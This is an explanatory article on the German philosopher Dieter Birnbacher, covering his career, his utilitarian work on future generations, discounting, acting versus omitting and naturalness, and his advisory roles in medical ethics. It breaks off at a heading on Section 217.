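# Dieter Birnbacher: his career, his ethics and his public advice

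## Who is Dieter Birnbacher, and how did he come to applied ethics?

Dieter Birnbacher (born 1946 in Dortmund) is a German philosopher who was a professor at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf from 1996 to 2012. He works in the analytic tradition and argues from a broadly utilitarian position, mostly about practical questions: what the living owe to people not yet born, whether letting someone die differs morally from killing, and how doctors and legislators should deal with the end of life. Many German students first encountered him as an editor and translator, through his paperback edition of John Stuart Mill and his collections of texts on ethics. He has advised medical bodies since the 1990s, and in 2016 he became president of the DGHS, a German association that campaigns for self-determined dying. Later he also wrote about robots and automated driving.

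### Training and posts

Birnbacher studied philosophy, English and general linguistics in Düsseldorf, Cambridge and Hamburg from 1966 to 1973, and took a B.A. at Cambridge in 1969. The universities appear in that order in IxTheo's *Birnbacher, Dieter 1946-*, a library authority record, and in Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Birnbacher, Dieter*, a short biography from a secular humanist foundation that he advises. Leopoldina's *Dieter Birnbacher*, his profile at the German national academy of sciences, omits Düsseldorf and places him at Cambridge from 1966 to 1969. He probably began in Düsseldorf and left for England soon after.

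Cambridge was one of the birthplaces of analytic philosophy. Analytic philosophers clarify concepts and test arguments step by step. Before they offer a theory of knowledge, for example, they ask how people use the word "know", and they try to reason so plainly that an opponent can point to the premise he rejects. This approach was still something of an import in Germany when Birnbacher was a student. The Nazis had driven out the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers who had been its main representatives in the German-speaking world. GAP's *Archive*, the news pages of the German Society for Analytic Philosophy, lists Wolfgang Stegmüller in Munich as one of the main figures who re-established the tradition after the war. Günther Patzig did similar work in Göttingen, partly by editing the logician Gottlob Frege, whom Germany had largely forgotten. An appreciation of Patzig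 from Universität Göttingen aptly calls this a "re-import".

Birnbacher took his doctorate in Hamburg in 1973 and a year later published a book on the same subject, *Die Logik der Kriterien* ("The Logic of Criteria"), about Ludwig Wittgenstein's late philosophy. Wittgenstein distinguished a criterion from a symptom, and one of his examples was medical. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus is the criterion for angina. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, something that experience has shown to accompany angina. The distinction is harder to apply to sensations. Groaning and clutching an injured leg seem to be more than statistical clues to pain, because children learn the word "pain" in connection with such behaviour. Yet people can groan without being in pain. So a criterion would have to support a claim because of what the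 words mean and still allow that the claim could be false, and philosophers have long disputed whether any evidence can do both.

For the next twenty years he held junior and middle-rank posts, first as an assistant and from 1978 as *Akademischer Rat*, a salaried university lecturer. According to the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, these posts were in Hannover and Essen. At Essen in 1988 he completed his Habilitation, the German qualification beyond the doctorate that traditionally opened the way to a professorship. He published his book on responsibility for future generations the same year. He became professor of philosophy at the University of Dortmund in 1993, then moved in 1996 to Düsseldorf, where he retired in 2012.

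### From Wittgenstein to energy policy

Birnbacher turned to practical questions almost as soon as he had finished his work on Wittgenstein's criteria. From 1974 to 1985 he belonged to a working group at the University of Essen called *Umwelt, Gesellschaft, Energie* ("Environment, Society, Energy", or AUGE). Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich, a physicist by training and professor of the philosophy of nature, headed the group. The university's founding senate had just set up an interdisciplinary research area on environment and society, and several philosophers joined the group. According to Rimbach (1992), in *Vom Reformmodell zur modernen Universität*, they studied how an industrial society would have to perceive nature to live in accord with it. The slogan was "peace with nature". Later projects in the same research area dealt with the understanding of nature in physics, business, art, medicine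 and law, and with whether a society can absorb a given energy system without damaging its political and social order.

The last of these was a political issue at the time. Meyer-Abich sat on the West German parliament's commission on future nuclear energy policy from 1979 to 1982. Ziesing, Meyer-Abich and colleagues (1986) report in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* that in 1980 the commission laid out four possible paths for the country's energy supply, two of them without nuclear power, and put off the choice between nuclear and non-nuclear paths until about 1990. Its members hoped it would be clear by then whether the country had saved enough energy to do without reactors. A philosopher close to such discussions would meet the problem of later generations as a practical one, since a decision for or against reactors binds people who have no vote on it.

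The clearest example of Birnbacher's own work in the group is *Was braucht der Mensch, um glücklich zu sein* ("What do people need to be happy?"), a 1979 collection on research into human needs and the critique of consumption that he edited with Meyer-Abich. The sources call him a member of the group, not its leader, and its collective work is hard to divide among individual members. The founders of the wider programme had wanted solutions for whole systems, but Rimbach, who writes with general pride about the university's environmental research, concedes that the programme mostly remained a set of separate projects within single disciplines.

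Work of this kind is applied ethics, the part of ethics that judges concrete practices. Its questions include whether a hospital may switch off a ventilator and whether a country may leave radioactive waste to its descendants. The answers depend on facts from medicine, engineering or economics as well as on moral principles, so a philosopher can rarely find them alone. Analytic training is still of some use, because people in a dispute about energy use words such as "need", "risk" and "responsibility" in several senses at once, and whether an argument holds can depend on which sense they mean.

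Birnbacher turned to Mill for the principles. In 1976 Reclam published his German translation of *Utilitarianism*, with his own notes and afterword. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Critics can attack each of its three claims separately: consequences decide what is right, the consequences that matter are gains and losses in well-being, and nobody's gain or loss counts for more because of who they are. Mill added that some pleasures are worth more than others of the same quantity. He also tried to show that justice, which seems to forbid sacrificing one person for the benefit of many, ultimately rests on utility. Opponents have never found this argument about justice convincing, and the same objection arises in medicine, where one patient's interests can conflict with those of several others.

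Utilitarianism suited the Essen questions. If well-being counts equally whoever has it, a person's date of birth is no obvious reason to count it less, and the same reasoning extends to animals that can suffer. A utilitarian is harder to win over to "peace with nature" if that means peace with rivers and mountains, which have no well-being.

Also in 1976, Birnbacher and the philosopher Norbert Hoerster published *Texte zur Ethik*, a general ethics reader that had reached its eleventh edition by 2000. Reclam published *Ökologie und Ethik* ("Ecology and Ethics") in 1980, with Birnbacher as sole editor, and a second ecological reader, *Ökophilosophie*, followed in 1997. He edited the 1980 volume for students midway through his years with the Essen group, when he was still working out his own position in the field. His monograph on the future came out in 1988.

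Birnbacher continued to work in theoretical philosophy after he took up applied ethics. He and Armin Burkhardt edited a volume on the state of Wittgenstein research in 1985, when he had been working on energy and the environment for a decade, and from 2009 to 2011 he led a project in a research group on causality, laws of nature and dispositions. Others of his generation also moved into applied ethics from theoretical work. Lumer and Wessels describe in *Ein Streiter für die analytische Philosophie* how Georg Meggle, two years older than Birnbacher, went from highly technical work on the theory of communication to applied ethics and political philosophy. Birnbacher started on applied ethics much earlier than Meggle, who finished his Habilitation on the theory of meaning in 1984.

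### A utilitarian reader of Schopenhauer

Birnbacher also has a long attachment to Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), which may at first seem odd for a translator of Mill. Schopenhauer taught that the world is fundamentally a blind, striving will, that life consists mostly of suffering, and that the best a person can do is to stop wanting. Birnbacher has written an introduction to him, edited several volumes about him, and served the Schopenhauer-Gesellschaft, the society that has supported research on him since 1911.

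His vice-presidency of the Schopenhauer-Gesellschaft is hard to date. The Leopoldina lists it as running from 1984 to 1986, but on the same page describes him as vice-president in the present tense. Biographies from the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung and the BBVA Foundation, a Spanish foundation that awards science prizes, also use the present tense, and both date from his time as DGHS president. Either he returned to the post later or the closing date of 1986 is a mistake. It is uncertain whether he still holds it at the end of 2026. His work on the society's yearbook is better documented. A publication list from Universität Mainz (2013) shows him as co-editor for 2004, 2006 and 2007, and he and Matthias Koßler are again the editors of the Schopenhauer-Gesellschaft's *Schopenhauer-Jahrbuch* (2025), which appeared in 2026.

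Schopenhauer is much closer to Mill in his ethics than in his metaphysics. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he traces human conduct to egoism, malice and compassion, and holds that only compassion gives an act moral worth. A compassionate person treats someone else's pain as a reason to act, much as people ordinarily treat their own. Compassion gives rise to justice, which keeps people from doing harm, and to loving-kindness, which moves them to help. The sufferer's species makes no difference, and Schopenhauer was scathing about Kant for condemning cruelty to animals chiefly because it makes people callous towards one another. A utilitarian can easily accept most of this, including the view that suffering matters wherever it occurs and for the sake of the one who suffers.

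Schopenhauer did not think that philosophers could command anyone to be good. He wanted them to start from the moral conduct that people already recognise and find its source. This is the "reconstructive" ethics in the title of Birnbacher's essay *Idee einer rekonstruktiven Ethik* (1990). Birnbacher sees Schopenhauer as partly tied to the past and partly ahead of his time, with ideas that matured fully in the twentieth century, such as a metaphysics based on experience. He thinks the old and the new mix in Schopenhauer's metaphysics, at times precariously. He finds the ethics much more unified, though he sees Kant's influence there too, especially in the central place that Schopenhauer gives to motive and moral disposition.

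A utilitarian has to disagree with Schopenhauer here. If the motive alone gives an act its worth, then a cold administrator who prevents a famine has done nothing of moral value, while a tender-hearted person whose help makes matters worse has. A utilitarian judges the act by its consequences and values compassion as a disposition that usually leads to good results. Compassion is also strongest towards people we can see or hear, and nobody can feel it in due proportion for millions of people who will live two centuries from now. Schopenhauer and Mill also differed on happiness, which Schopenhauer regarded as no more than relief from want or pain, whereas Mill counted pleasure as a good in its own right. Birnbacher took up the subject of compassion in a lecture at Trier in April 2019. Its title, in the programme of Universität Trier's *200 Jahre „Die Welt als Wille und Vorstellung“* (2019),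 referred to both the reach and the limits of the "ethics of compassion".

Outside ethics, Birnbacher finds Schopenhauer's view of the mind of lasting interest. Among the forward-looking elements of Schopenhauer's thought, the 1990 essay includes the idea that everything in consciousness depends on physical nature, and even that bodily and mental processes are identical. In *Schopenhauer und die moderne Neurophilosophie*, Birnbacher (2005) connects Schopenhauer with neurophilosophy, a research programme that owes its name to the American philosopher Patricia Churchland. Birnbacher treats it as the heir to philosophical anthropology, a German school that from the 1920s drew its picture of the human being mainly from biology. In his introduction *Schopenhauer*, first published in 2009, Birnbacher (2020) uses the phrase "secondary role of reason" in a chapter heading. The phrase fits Schopenhauer's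 view that the will is the driving force and the intellect serves it.

### Recognition

The Leopoldina elected Birnbacher in 2004. Its current entry, *Professor Dr Dieter Birnbacher*, places him in the section for the philosophy of science and describes his field as the practical application of science in medicine, environmental policy and nature conservation. Düsseldorf gave him its medal of honour in 2011, and the University of Münster awarded him an honorary doctorate in 2012. Universität Münster's *Sektionen*, from the programme of the 2014 German philosophy congress, lists his name beside the section on applied ethics.

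Birnbacher received the Frege Prize in 2018. The Society for Analytic Philosophy awards it about every three years to a German-speaking philosopher for outstanding work in the analytic tradition. It carries no money, and the work does not have to relate to Frege. Wolfgang Künne, Rüdiger Bittner and Wolfgang Spohn had received it before him. Birnbacher is best known for his work on nuclear waste, climate and dying, so in choosing him, analytic philosophers were honouring applied ethics as part of their own discipline. That October he gave the evening lecture at a Göttingen symposium for Patzig, who had died in February. His subject, according to the programme from Universität Göttingen (2018), was philosophy as the public use of reason.

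The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung and the Hans-Albert-Institut celebrated Birnbacher's eightieth birthday at the foundation's seat on the last weekend of November 2026. The institute, named after the critical rationalist Hans Albert, advises on ethics and science, and Birnbacher was a founding member of its advisory board. The hosts' own account, Humanistischer Pressedienst's *Vernunft und Verantwortung* (2026), is naturally warm. The sociologist Michael Baurmann and the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt, who have known him for decades, recalled how his composure disarmed his critics. Michael Schmidt-Salomon of the foundation compared him to Captain Picard of *Star Trek*, who thinks through the consequences before he decides. The evening ended with prizes for four essays on the question "What would a good future be?"

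## What do his main books argue?

In *Verantwortung für zukünftige Generationen* ("Responsibility for Future Generations", 1988), Birnbacher asked what people now alive owe to those not yet born. He reworked the argument in papers and lectures for decades and applied it to the climate in *Klimaethik* (2016). *Tun und Unterlassen* ("Acting and Refraining", 1995) and *Natürlichkeit* ("Naturalness", 2006) examine two distinctions that people often use as excuses. They say that they only let a harm happen, or that nature was only taking its course.

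### Duties to people not yet born

In *Responsibility for Future Generations*, a lecture he gave in Warsaw, Birnbacher (2009) counts as valuable whatever a conscious being itself finds satisfying. He knows that people also value dignity, harmony and beauty, but he argues that anyone who wants to impose a duty on others must give them reasons they can understand and accept. Philosophers still disagree about harmony and beauty, whereas he thinks every serious theory of value at least grants that satisfaction is good.

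He also adds a premise of impartiality. Anyone who makes a moral judgement claims that everyone should accept it, so the judgement has to be made from a standpoint that favours nobody, and preferring a benefit merely because it comes now is a bias. His remaining premise is the factual one that present decisions have effects far into the future, some of them irreversible. An extinct species, for example, is lost to every later generation. As a utilitarian, he concludes that the present generation should save or invest whenever later people would gain more than it gives up. This duty extends as far ahead as anyone can foresee.

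The philosopher Werner Becker objected that responsibility belongs to roles in small groups, and that it becomes vague once abstract individuals owe it to strangers they can never know. Birnbacher accepts the parent or teacher as the model case but denies that responsibility is limited to such roles. He argues that people already have duties to avoid risks whose victims nobody can name in advance, and that one function of morality is to protect people beyond those we feel affection for. He also concedes that "the present generation" cannot act, and uses the phrase as shorthand for governments, leading industrialists and others with real influence.

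Birnbacher's theory of value has a consequence that troubles conservationists. If nobody, now or later, had any interest in a species or an ancient forest, there would be no duty to preserve it for people's sake. But he expects people to want wild places more as they grow richer and those places become scarcer, so he thinks indifference today is a poor guide to what later generations would miss. The strength of this case for preserving the forest depends on how reliable his forecast of people's tastes is.

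### Discounting

Economists who compare costs and benefits over long periods usually discount, which means they give a future benefit or harm less weight the later it occurs. For example, using figures that are not Birnbacher's, at a yearly discount rate of 5%, 1,000 deaths in 100 years count as about 8 deaths today (1,000 / 1.05^100 ≈ 7.6). The same 1,000 deaths in 200 years count as less than a tenth of one death.

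Discounting makes sense for money. If savings earn 5% a year after inflation, about €7,600 invested now will grow to €1 million in a century. Birnbacher accepts discounting for money, and for goods measurable in money, wherever one can expect such a return. But a death a century from now is just as bad for the person who dies as a death today.

He also accepts discounting for uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with discounting for time. If there is an even chance that someone will find a cure before a slow poison in the groundwater kills anyone, the expected number of deaths falls by half, whether the danger is ten years away or a thousand. Uncertainty tends to grow with distance in time, so remote harms often deserve less weight in planning, but a remote harm that is certain deserves full weight.

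Birnbacher disagrees with the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare that the logic of moral language rules out any preference for the near future. Hare argued that moral judgements must treat like cases alike, and that the date is not a relevant difference. Birnbacher replies that a rule that everyone owes more to their children than to their grandchildren mentions only relative distance, and anyone can apply it consistently. He thinks the rule violates impartiality, not the logic of moral language.

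Opponents can therefore challenge this point. In *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, where 𝛿 is the rate at which someone discounts for time alone, Mogensen (2019) asks whether a generation may favour its nearer descendants much as people favour their relatives. He finds that this "discounting for kinship" has apparent limitations, but that they largely disappear when the question is how a society should discount. Birnbacher's lecture contains a general answer to such views. Adam Smith observed that a man would lose more sleep over the loss of his little finger than over the deaths of a million strangers, but still wanted an impartial observer to correct this for moral purposes. For Birnbacher, morality is meant to take the place of affection where affection is lacking. This is a good reason to doubt that feelings settle the matter, but it does not show that all partiality is a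 mistake, and few people think it is wrong to favour their own children.

In *Can discounting be justified?*, Birnbacher (2003) rejects discounting future well-being in principle but cautiously defends it as a pragmatic option for "a world of limited altruism". A somewhat less demanding rule may benefit remote generations more than a perfect rule that people ignore.

### How much can the future demand?

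The ideal and the practicable also differ on how much each generation should sacrifice. If only total well-being matters, the poorest generations may have to save the most. People rebuilding after a war could do a great deal for their successors. A very rich generation with inexhaustible resources would have no duty to save, since further wealth would hardly improve anyone's life. Birnbacher expects material well-being to keep rising, so he cannot dismiss the case as far-fetched. Müller-Salo (2017), in *Gerechtigkeit und Verantwortung als Paradigmen der Zukunftsethik*, quotes Birnbacher's admission in his 1988 book that a utilitarian can only accept such inequality as "tragic" and unavoidable.

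In the Warsaw lecture Birnbacher calls the unfairness undeniable and proposes to limit it. He says people are not automatically obliged to bring about the ideal outcome, and their obligations should stay within reasonable bounds. Nobody can ask today's poorest countries to save for the future when they have enough problems already. He also argues that sacrifice looks much less unfair if later people will be worse off, because it then averts a disaster instead of making the rich richer. The limit is hard to set because he justifies departures from impartiality by how far people can be expected to comply, and on that basis a more selfish generation would seem to owe less.

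He is just as critical of theories that ask too little. On a minimal reading of sustainable development, each generation need only pass on the stock of resources it inherited. If the next generation is 50% larger, the same stock leaves each person with two-thirds as much, which is why the philosopher Gregory Kavka wanted to measure shares per head. The rule also permits waste. Later people may regret that their ancestors burnt oil they could have used far more efficiently as a chemical raw material. John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off can do even worse when applied across generations. Birnbacher points out that if each generation expects its successors to be better off anyway, nobody saves and humanity remains at the level of hunter-gatherers. Rawls changed his principles for relations between generations to avoid this result.

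Population size raises a different problem, since present choices affect how many people there will be. Günther Patzig held that people must provide for those who will live anyway but have no duty to ensure that anyone does. In his view, humanity becoming sterile would be regrettable but would wrong nobody. Birnbacher calls this an extreme position. Some Catholic theologians take the opposite extreme and demand reproduction even if life might not be worth living. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, lies in between. On this view, even a painless end to conscious life would be a moral disaster as long as people find life worth living.

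The total view has a well-known problem. Ten billion people with 10 units of well-being each have 100 billion units in total, whereas 200 billion people with one unit each have 200 billion. The second world is therefore better on the total view, though life there is barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the "repugnant conclusion". An appeal to reasonable burdens does not remove it, because the problem is the ranking of the two worlds. Müller-Salo regards such examples as useful tests of a principle but remote from practice, since no generation creates whole populations to order or can pass on a level of happiness.

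Müller-Salo's own objection is practical. To divide a birthday cake equally, the host must know the size of the cake and the number of children. Dividing the world's goods among generations would likewise require knowing what resources there will ever be and how many people will claim them, which nobody can know. Müller-Salo therefore prefers theories concerned with whether people can answer for the risks they are taking now. His objection is serious for any theory that aims at the best total across generations. Birnbacher can reply that rules and institutions need only move decisions in the right direction, and his proposals are modest in this way. They include official spokespeople for future generations, lawsuits by associations on their behalf, and an international commission that could at least denounce policies that harm them.

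### Motivating real people

Rules for real people also have to appeal to motives those people have. Birnbacher (2006), in *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future?*, thinks that most people in rich countries already accept duties to posterity but fail to act on them. In a 2001 survey in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, half the respondents saw a high or very high potential for catastrophe in climate change, but only 11% connected responsibility for it with their own behaviour. The motive to act is weak because future victims are anonymous and cannot retaliate, and because no one can be sure that later generations will carry on the work.

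One remedy is what the Australian philosopher John Passmore called a "chain of love", in which each generation cares only for its children and grandchildren, but they in turn care for theirs. In Birnbacher's numerical model, a generation's overall welfare is its own net welfare, plus half the overall welfare of its children's generation and a quarter of its grandchildren's (*U*ₙ = *E*ₙ + 0.5 *U*ₙ₊₁ + 0.25 *U*ₙ₊₂). He then compares a future in which a resource runs short from generation 4 onwards with one in which generation 1 pays for a substitute, such as fusion power.

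| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage: net welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortage: overall welfare | 5.94 | 5.69 | 4.38 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Investment: net welfare | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Investment: overall welfare | 7.75 | 9.25 | 8.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Generation 1 gives up half of its own net welfare and still ends up better off overall, although it cares directly only about generations 2 and 3 and the shortage would begin later. The result depends on foresight and fairly strong sympathy. Birnbacher calls the model "hopelessly unrealistic" because it treats a generation as a single agent. Wealthy parents leave money to children who would have been comfortable anyway, and the regions most exposed to future shortages can least afford to prevent them.

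### The climate

Climate change has nearly all the features that make duties to the future hard to act on, because the damage comes late, far from its source, and mostly to people who did little to cause it. In his introductory book *Klimaethik*, Birnbacher (2016) holds industrial countries mainly responsible for cutting emissions, compensating for damage and helping others adapt. He also ties climate policy to the fight against poverty, since rising seas threaten Bangladesh more than the Netherlands, which can afford better defences.

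The economist Hans-Werner Sinn dismissed an ethics that weights all future generations equally as unrealistic and politically ineffective, a "Nirvana ethics". He argued that today's children and grandchildren already represent future people well enough. Birnbacher replies that opponents of votes for women used to say that fathers and husbands already represented them. He also notes that Sinn's own book shows a strong concern for posterity and is really aimed at well-meant policies that achieve little, such as replacing fossil fuels with biofuels without realistically assessing the consequences. The suffrage comparison refutes the claim about representation, but Sinn's worry about effectiveness remains, and Birnbacher partly shares it. He writes that ethics can set distant goals and advise elected bodies, while how to reach those goals is a matter for political judgement.

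In the book, human rights set both the goal of climate policy and the limits on its means. Climate policy should prevent conditions that would violate the rights of the next generations, but it must not threaten the rights of people alive now, however urgent the change of course. This protects people more firmly than a simple sum of well-being would, though a strict utilitarian would ask why the limit should hold if breaking it did more good.

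### Doing harm and letting it happen

Birnbacher thinks responsibility for someone normally requires action as well as restraint. Yet many people feel that letting harm happen is less bad than causing it. If they are right, a generation that fails to prevent a disaster is less to blame than one that causes it.

In 1975 the American philosopher James Rachels devised a pair of cases to isolate the difference between killing and letting die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones enters the bathroom planning to drown his own young cousin for the same reason, but the boy slips, hits his head and slides under the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head down if necessary. The motive, the intention and the outcome are the same in both cases, and Jones could have saved the boy with no effort. If killing were worse in itself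 than letting die, Smith's behaviour would be worse than Jones's, but few people think it is.

In *Tun und Unterlassen* Birnbacher reaches the same verdict on acting and omitting in general. He argues that the difference between them is real and can be described without moral terms, but has no moral weight of its own. The moral difference comes from factors that usually accompany it. People who kill mostly intend the death, whereas people who fail to help often do not. A violent act makes harm very likely, while a failure to help may leave time for another rescuer. As Birnbacher explains in the Warsaw lecture, a duty to act also takes more effort and interferes more with a person's other interests than a duty to abstain. Anyone can refrain from killing everybody on earth at the same time, even while asleep, but nobody could save them all. These factors are missing in the case of Jones, so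 they cannot excuse his failure to act.

Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, had argued for the opposite view by comparing two rescues. A driver hurrying to save five people from the rising tide may leave one person elsewhere to drown, but he may not run over someone trapped on the road in order to reach the five. One person dies and five survive in both cases. Foot concluded that people have a stronger claim not to suffer interference than to receive help. A consequentialist like Birnbacher has to answer by pointing to wider effects. We would live in fear if anyone might kill us whenever it saved more lives, but a rescuer who helps others first creates no such fear. This explains why a general permission to kill would be disastrous, but it explains less well why the person on the road has a grievance of his own, even if nobody ever hears about the case. Rachels's example does not settle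 the matter either, since a motive as vile as Smith's could hide a smaller difference between the two acts.

The comparison assumes that an omission can cause something, a view Birnbacher and David Hommen defended in *Negative Kausalität* ("Negative Causation", 2012). Birnbacher's approach belongs to a tradition, running from Mill to the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, that explains causes as conditions. Suppose a neighbour promises to water the plants during someone's holiday, forgets, and the plants die. Dry soil, hot weather and the absence of watering were together enough to kill them. If the neighbour had watered them, the remaining conditions would not have been enough. An absence can therefore be as necessary a part of the set as the heat. It is hard to see how an omission could kill a plant if causing means pushing or transferring energy.

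The trouble is that nobody else watered the plants either, yet we blame only the neighbour, because the neighbour promised to. German criminal law similarly punishes a failure to prevent a harm only if the person had a legal duty to prevent it, and it allows a milder sentence than for an act. Bottek, in *Unterlassungen und ihre Folgen*, argues that denying that omissions have consequences would cause great difficulties for ethics and law. He argues that most theories of causation can accommodate such consequences, though he finds none of the theories plausible. Randolph Clarke is more sceptical in *Omissions*. He argues that when distraction "makes" a driver forget the milk, it causes the driver to drive on, which is incompatible with buying milk, but does not produce an omission as a further thing. This example concerns omissions as effects, so it does not directly refute the claim that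 they can be causes, but it leaves Birnbacher and Hommen needing to explain what does the causing when nothing happens.

### Is the natural better?

People also tend to fear natural dangers less than man-made ones and to tolerate them more readily, even when they could prevent them. Birnbacher calls this the "naturalness bonus". In *Natürlichkeit* (2006), he traces its motives and history and looks at fields such as reproductive medicine, genetics and farming. His encyclopedia article *Naturalness* (2019) summarizes the argument.

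In the most common sense, something is natural if it would exist in the same form without human beings. This is a matter of degree. Every artefact consists of natural material, and even the protected wilderness of North America is not untouched, because people had decimated its large mammals before Columbus. In a second sense, something is natural if it fits nature's purposes. A doctor who cures an otherwise fatal disease acts naturally in this sense, by helping the body do what it does only imperfectly on its own. In a third sense, "natural" means normal or morally right.

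The last sense cannot support a moral argument, because calling a practice unnatural would merely repeat that it is wrong. The appeal to purposes is not much stronger. Nature as a whole pursues no goal, and talk of its purposes makes little sense without a creator, whose existence not everyone accepts. Even if nature had purposes, someone would still have to show why people should obey them. The remaining sense is independence from human beings, but Birnbacher points out that hardly anyone treats this consistently as a value, since doing so would mean rejecting medicine and all the techniques of civilisation. An American presidential council on bioethics, known for its conservatism, did not object to parents choosing a child's sex by timing conception, but did object to sorting sperm for the same purpose.

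He thinks appeals to nature are not always foolish, because "natural" often stands in for a better reason. Such appeals can protect parents from the demand to control the quality of their children, keep planning out of a part of life where people value spontaneity, or express caution about new techniques with unknown long-term risks. Each of these reasons has limits, because leaving things to nature also carries risks. Once doctors can prevent a hereditary disease, a decision not to do so needs a justification too, a view consistent with *Tun und Unterlassen*.

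The Australian philosopher Robert Elliot defended a stronger view of naturalness. Suppose a mining company destroys a landscape and later restores it so well that no one can tell the difference. Elliot compares the result to a forged painting, which is worth less than the original however perfect it looks. Birnbacher accepts the point about art. If a living composer wrote a symphony in Beethoven's style, its value would be doubtful, because we judge a work partly by what was new when it was written. But a valley is neither original nor innovative, so he thinks the comparison fails. He allows two exceptions. A natural monument has to be the real thing to serve as a record of the past, and a tree or an animal that someone has grown to love is as irreplaceable as a person.

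A defender of Elliot could drop the comparison with art and say that people value wild places because nobody made them. Under Birnbacher's theory of value, that preference counts like any other, but the restored valley is worth less only if someone, now or later, minds the difference.

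## What did he do as an adviser on medicine and dying?

For many years Birnbacher helped write the advice doctors receive on whether to treat a disease or let it run its course. He did this on a university committee that reviews research, on a national commission of the medical profession, and in private associations that openly take sides.

### Committees and their powers

The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung lists Birnbacher as a member of the ethics committee of the Düsseldorf medical faculty, which reviews individual research projects. German universities have had such committees since the early 1970s. Taupitz (2022) explains in *25 Jahre Zentrale Ethikkommission* that people from several disciplines examine a research plan before researchers try anything on patients or volunteers, and judge whether it is ethically and legally defensible. The committees protect participants from excessive danger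 and researchers from their own eagerness. Some studies, such as those in drug research, cannot start without a committee's approval. Taupitz, a law professor, remarks that committees with this power mainly check whether a project is legal.

The Zentrale Ethikkommission (ZEKO), the Central Ethics Commission at the German Medical Association, publishes opinions on questions of principle but has no power to approve or stop anything. The association's board founded it in 1994, when Germany had no national ethics council, and one attraction was that doctors could act before the state did. It has up to 16 members, including doctors, lawyers, scientists and philosophers or theologians, who serve three-year terms. The board appoints them and pays the costs, but the members choose their own subjects and publish without the board's consent. Taupitz, who became chair in 2016, considers ZEKO a success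 but admits that one can seldom prove its effect on a political decision. Academic authors cite its opinions.

Some short biographies call Birnbacher a member of ZEKO, and others call him its president. According to Taupitz, he was a member from its fourth term, which began in May 2004, to its eighth, which began in November 2016 and should have ended in 2019. He chaired it during the seventh, from 23 August 2013 to 30 September 2016. When Taupitz counted, 60 people had sat on the commission, and only one had served more terms than Birnbacher.

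The private bodies have no official powers. Birnbacher has advised the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung since 2008, and in 2020 the foundation set up the Hans-Albert-Institut as its secular council. According to Humanistischer Pressedienst, the institute aims for arguments that are neutral between world views. But being secular is itself a position in Germany, where even ZEKO's organisers ask the churches and the Jewish and Muslim umbrella organisations to propose members. The DGHS, founded in 1980, does not claim to be neutral.

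### Advice to doctors on doping

Birnbacher was lead author of ZEKO's opinion on doping, published in 2009 in the doctors' weekly Deutsches Ärzteblatt. Since November 2007, doctors had faced up to three years in prison under German law for prescribing or giving drugs for doping in sport. The law did not settle what a doctor should do after merely learning that a patient was doping. The commission also asked why doping is wrong, because it did not think public disapproval was enough to justify a ban.

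It found no single argument strong enough to justify the ban on doping, so it based the ban on several together. One concerns the meaning of sport. People watch sport to see what talent and training can do, which makes it a special area with its own rules. A musician may take beta blockers for stage fright because the drug helps him show what he can do, but a marksman may not take them for trembling because a steady hand is part of what the competition tests. Being unnatural does not make doping wrong, since years of training are hardly natural either. This reasoning clearly recalls Birnbacher's *Natürlichkeit*.

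Doping is also unfair as long as most athletes obey the rules. Allowing everyone to dope would remove this objection, but the commission saw nothing to gain from that. Either all athletes would benefit equally and might as well not dope, or success would depend on who found the best drugs and whose body responded best to them.

The argument from health is less straightforward. The commission held that adults have a constitutional right to harm themselves, so the danger to an athlete is not enough to justify punishing that athlete. A doctor who helps is different, because he exposes someone else to a risk that no legitimate interest outweighs. An athlete might answer that wanting to win is a legitimate interest. The commission can reject this only by relying on its other arguments, above all unfairness, and these are weaker where nobody competes. It conceded that a ban is harder to justify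 in leisure sport, but did not want to exempt leisure sport altogether.

The commission told doctors to warn a doping patient of the risks and keep a record of the warning, but not to report the patient. It ranked confidentiality above the public interest in catching dopers. It made an exception for children and teenagers if informing their parents or guardians was unlikely to help. It also said that doctors should not turn dopers away as a rule, since athletes without medical supervision might take greater risks, and that a doctor working for a sports federation that tolerates doping should resign.

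As chair of the Zentrale Ethikkommission, Birnbacher left much of the drafting to others. Its *Jahresbericht der Zentralen Kommission zur Wahrung ethischer Grundsätze in der Medizin* for 2015 names other members as leaders of all three working groups. One group looked for ways to help patients with impaired judgement, such as people with dementia, make their own decisions. Another dealt with patients who go abroad for treatment, including treatment that is illegal in Germany. The third examined how doctors estimate the age of unaccompanied young refugees. *Menschenrechtsbeauftragte der BLÄK*, a report by the Bavarian medical chamber's human rights officer, mentions talks on age estimation between Birnbacher and Ulrich Clever, the German Medical Association's human rights officer.

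ZEKO also nominated Birnbacher and three colleagues to a group that revised the guideline for diagnosing brain death. The new version came out in March 2015. Doctors follow it before removing organs from a dead donor, so this was probably the closest his work for ZEKO came to making a rule.

### Testing embryos

In 2011 Birnbacher contributed to a statement on preimplantation diagnosis (*Präimplantationsdiagnostik*) by the ethics commission of the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung. In this procedure, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, test the embryos for a hereditary disease and transfer only unaffected ones to the womb. The German parliament was deciding that year whether to ban it. Opponents said that an embryo deserves full protection from the start, and that selecting embryos implies that disabled people are unwelcome.

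Birnbacher's theory of value gives little support to the first objection, because an embryo of a few cells is not conscious. The second is harder for him to set aside, because it concerns living people who can feel rejected. Parliament permitted the test only within narrow limits. As Taupitz describes the law, an ethics committee must review and approve each case before doctors may carry out the test. ZEKO has never had such power over individual patients.

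### Section 217 and the 2020 judgment

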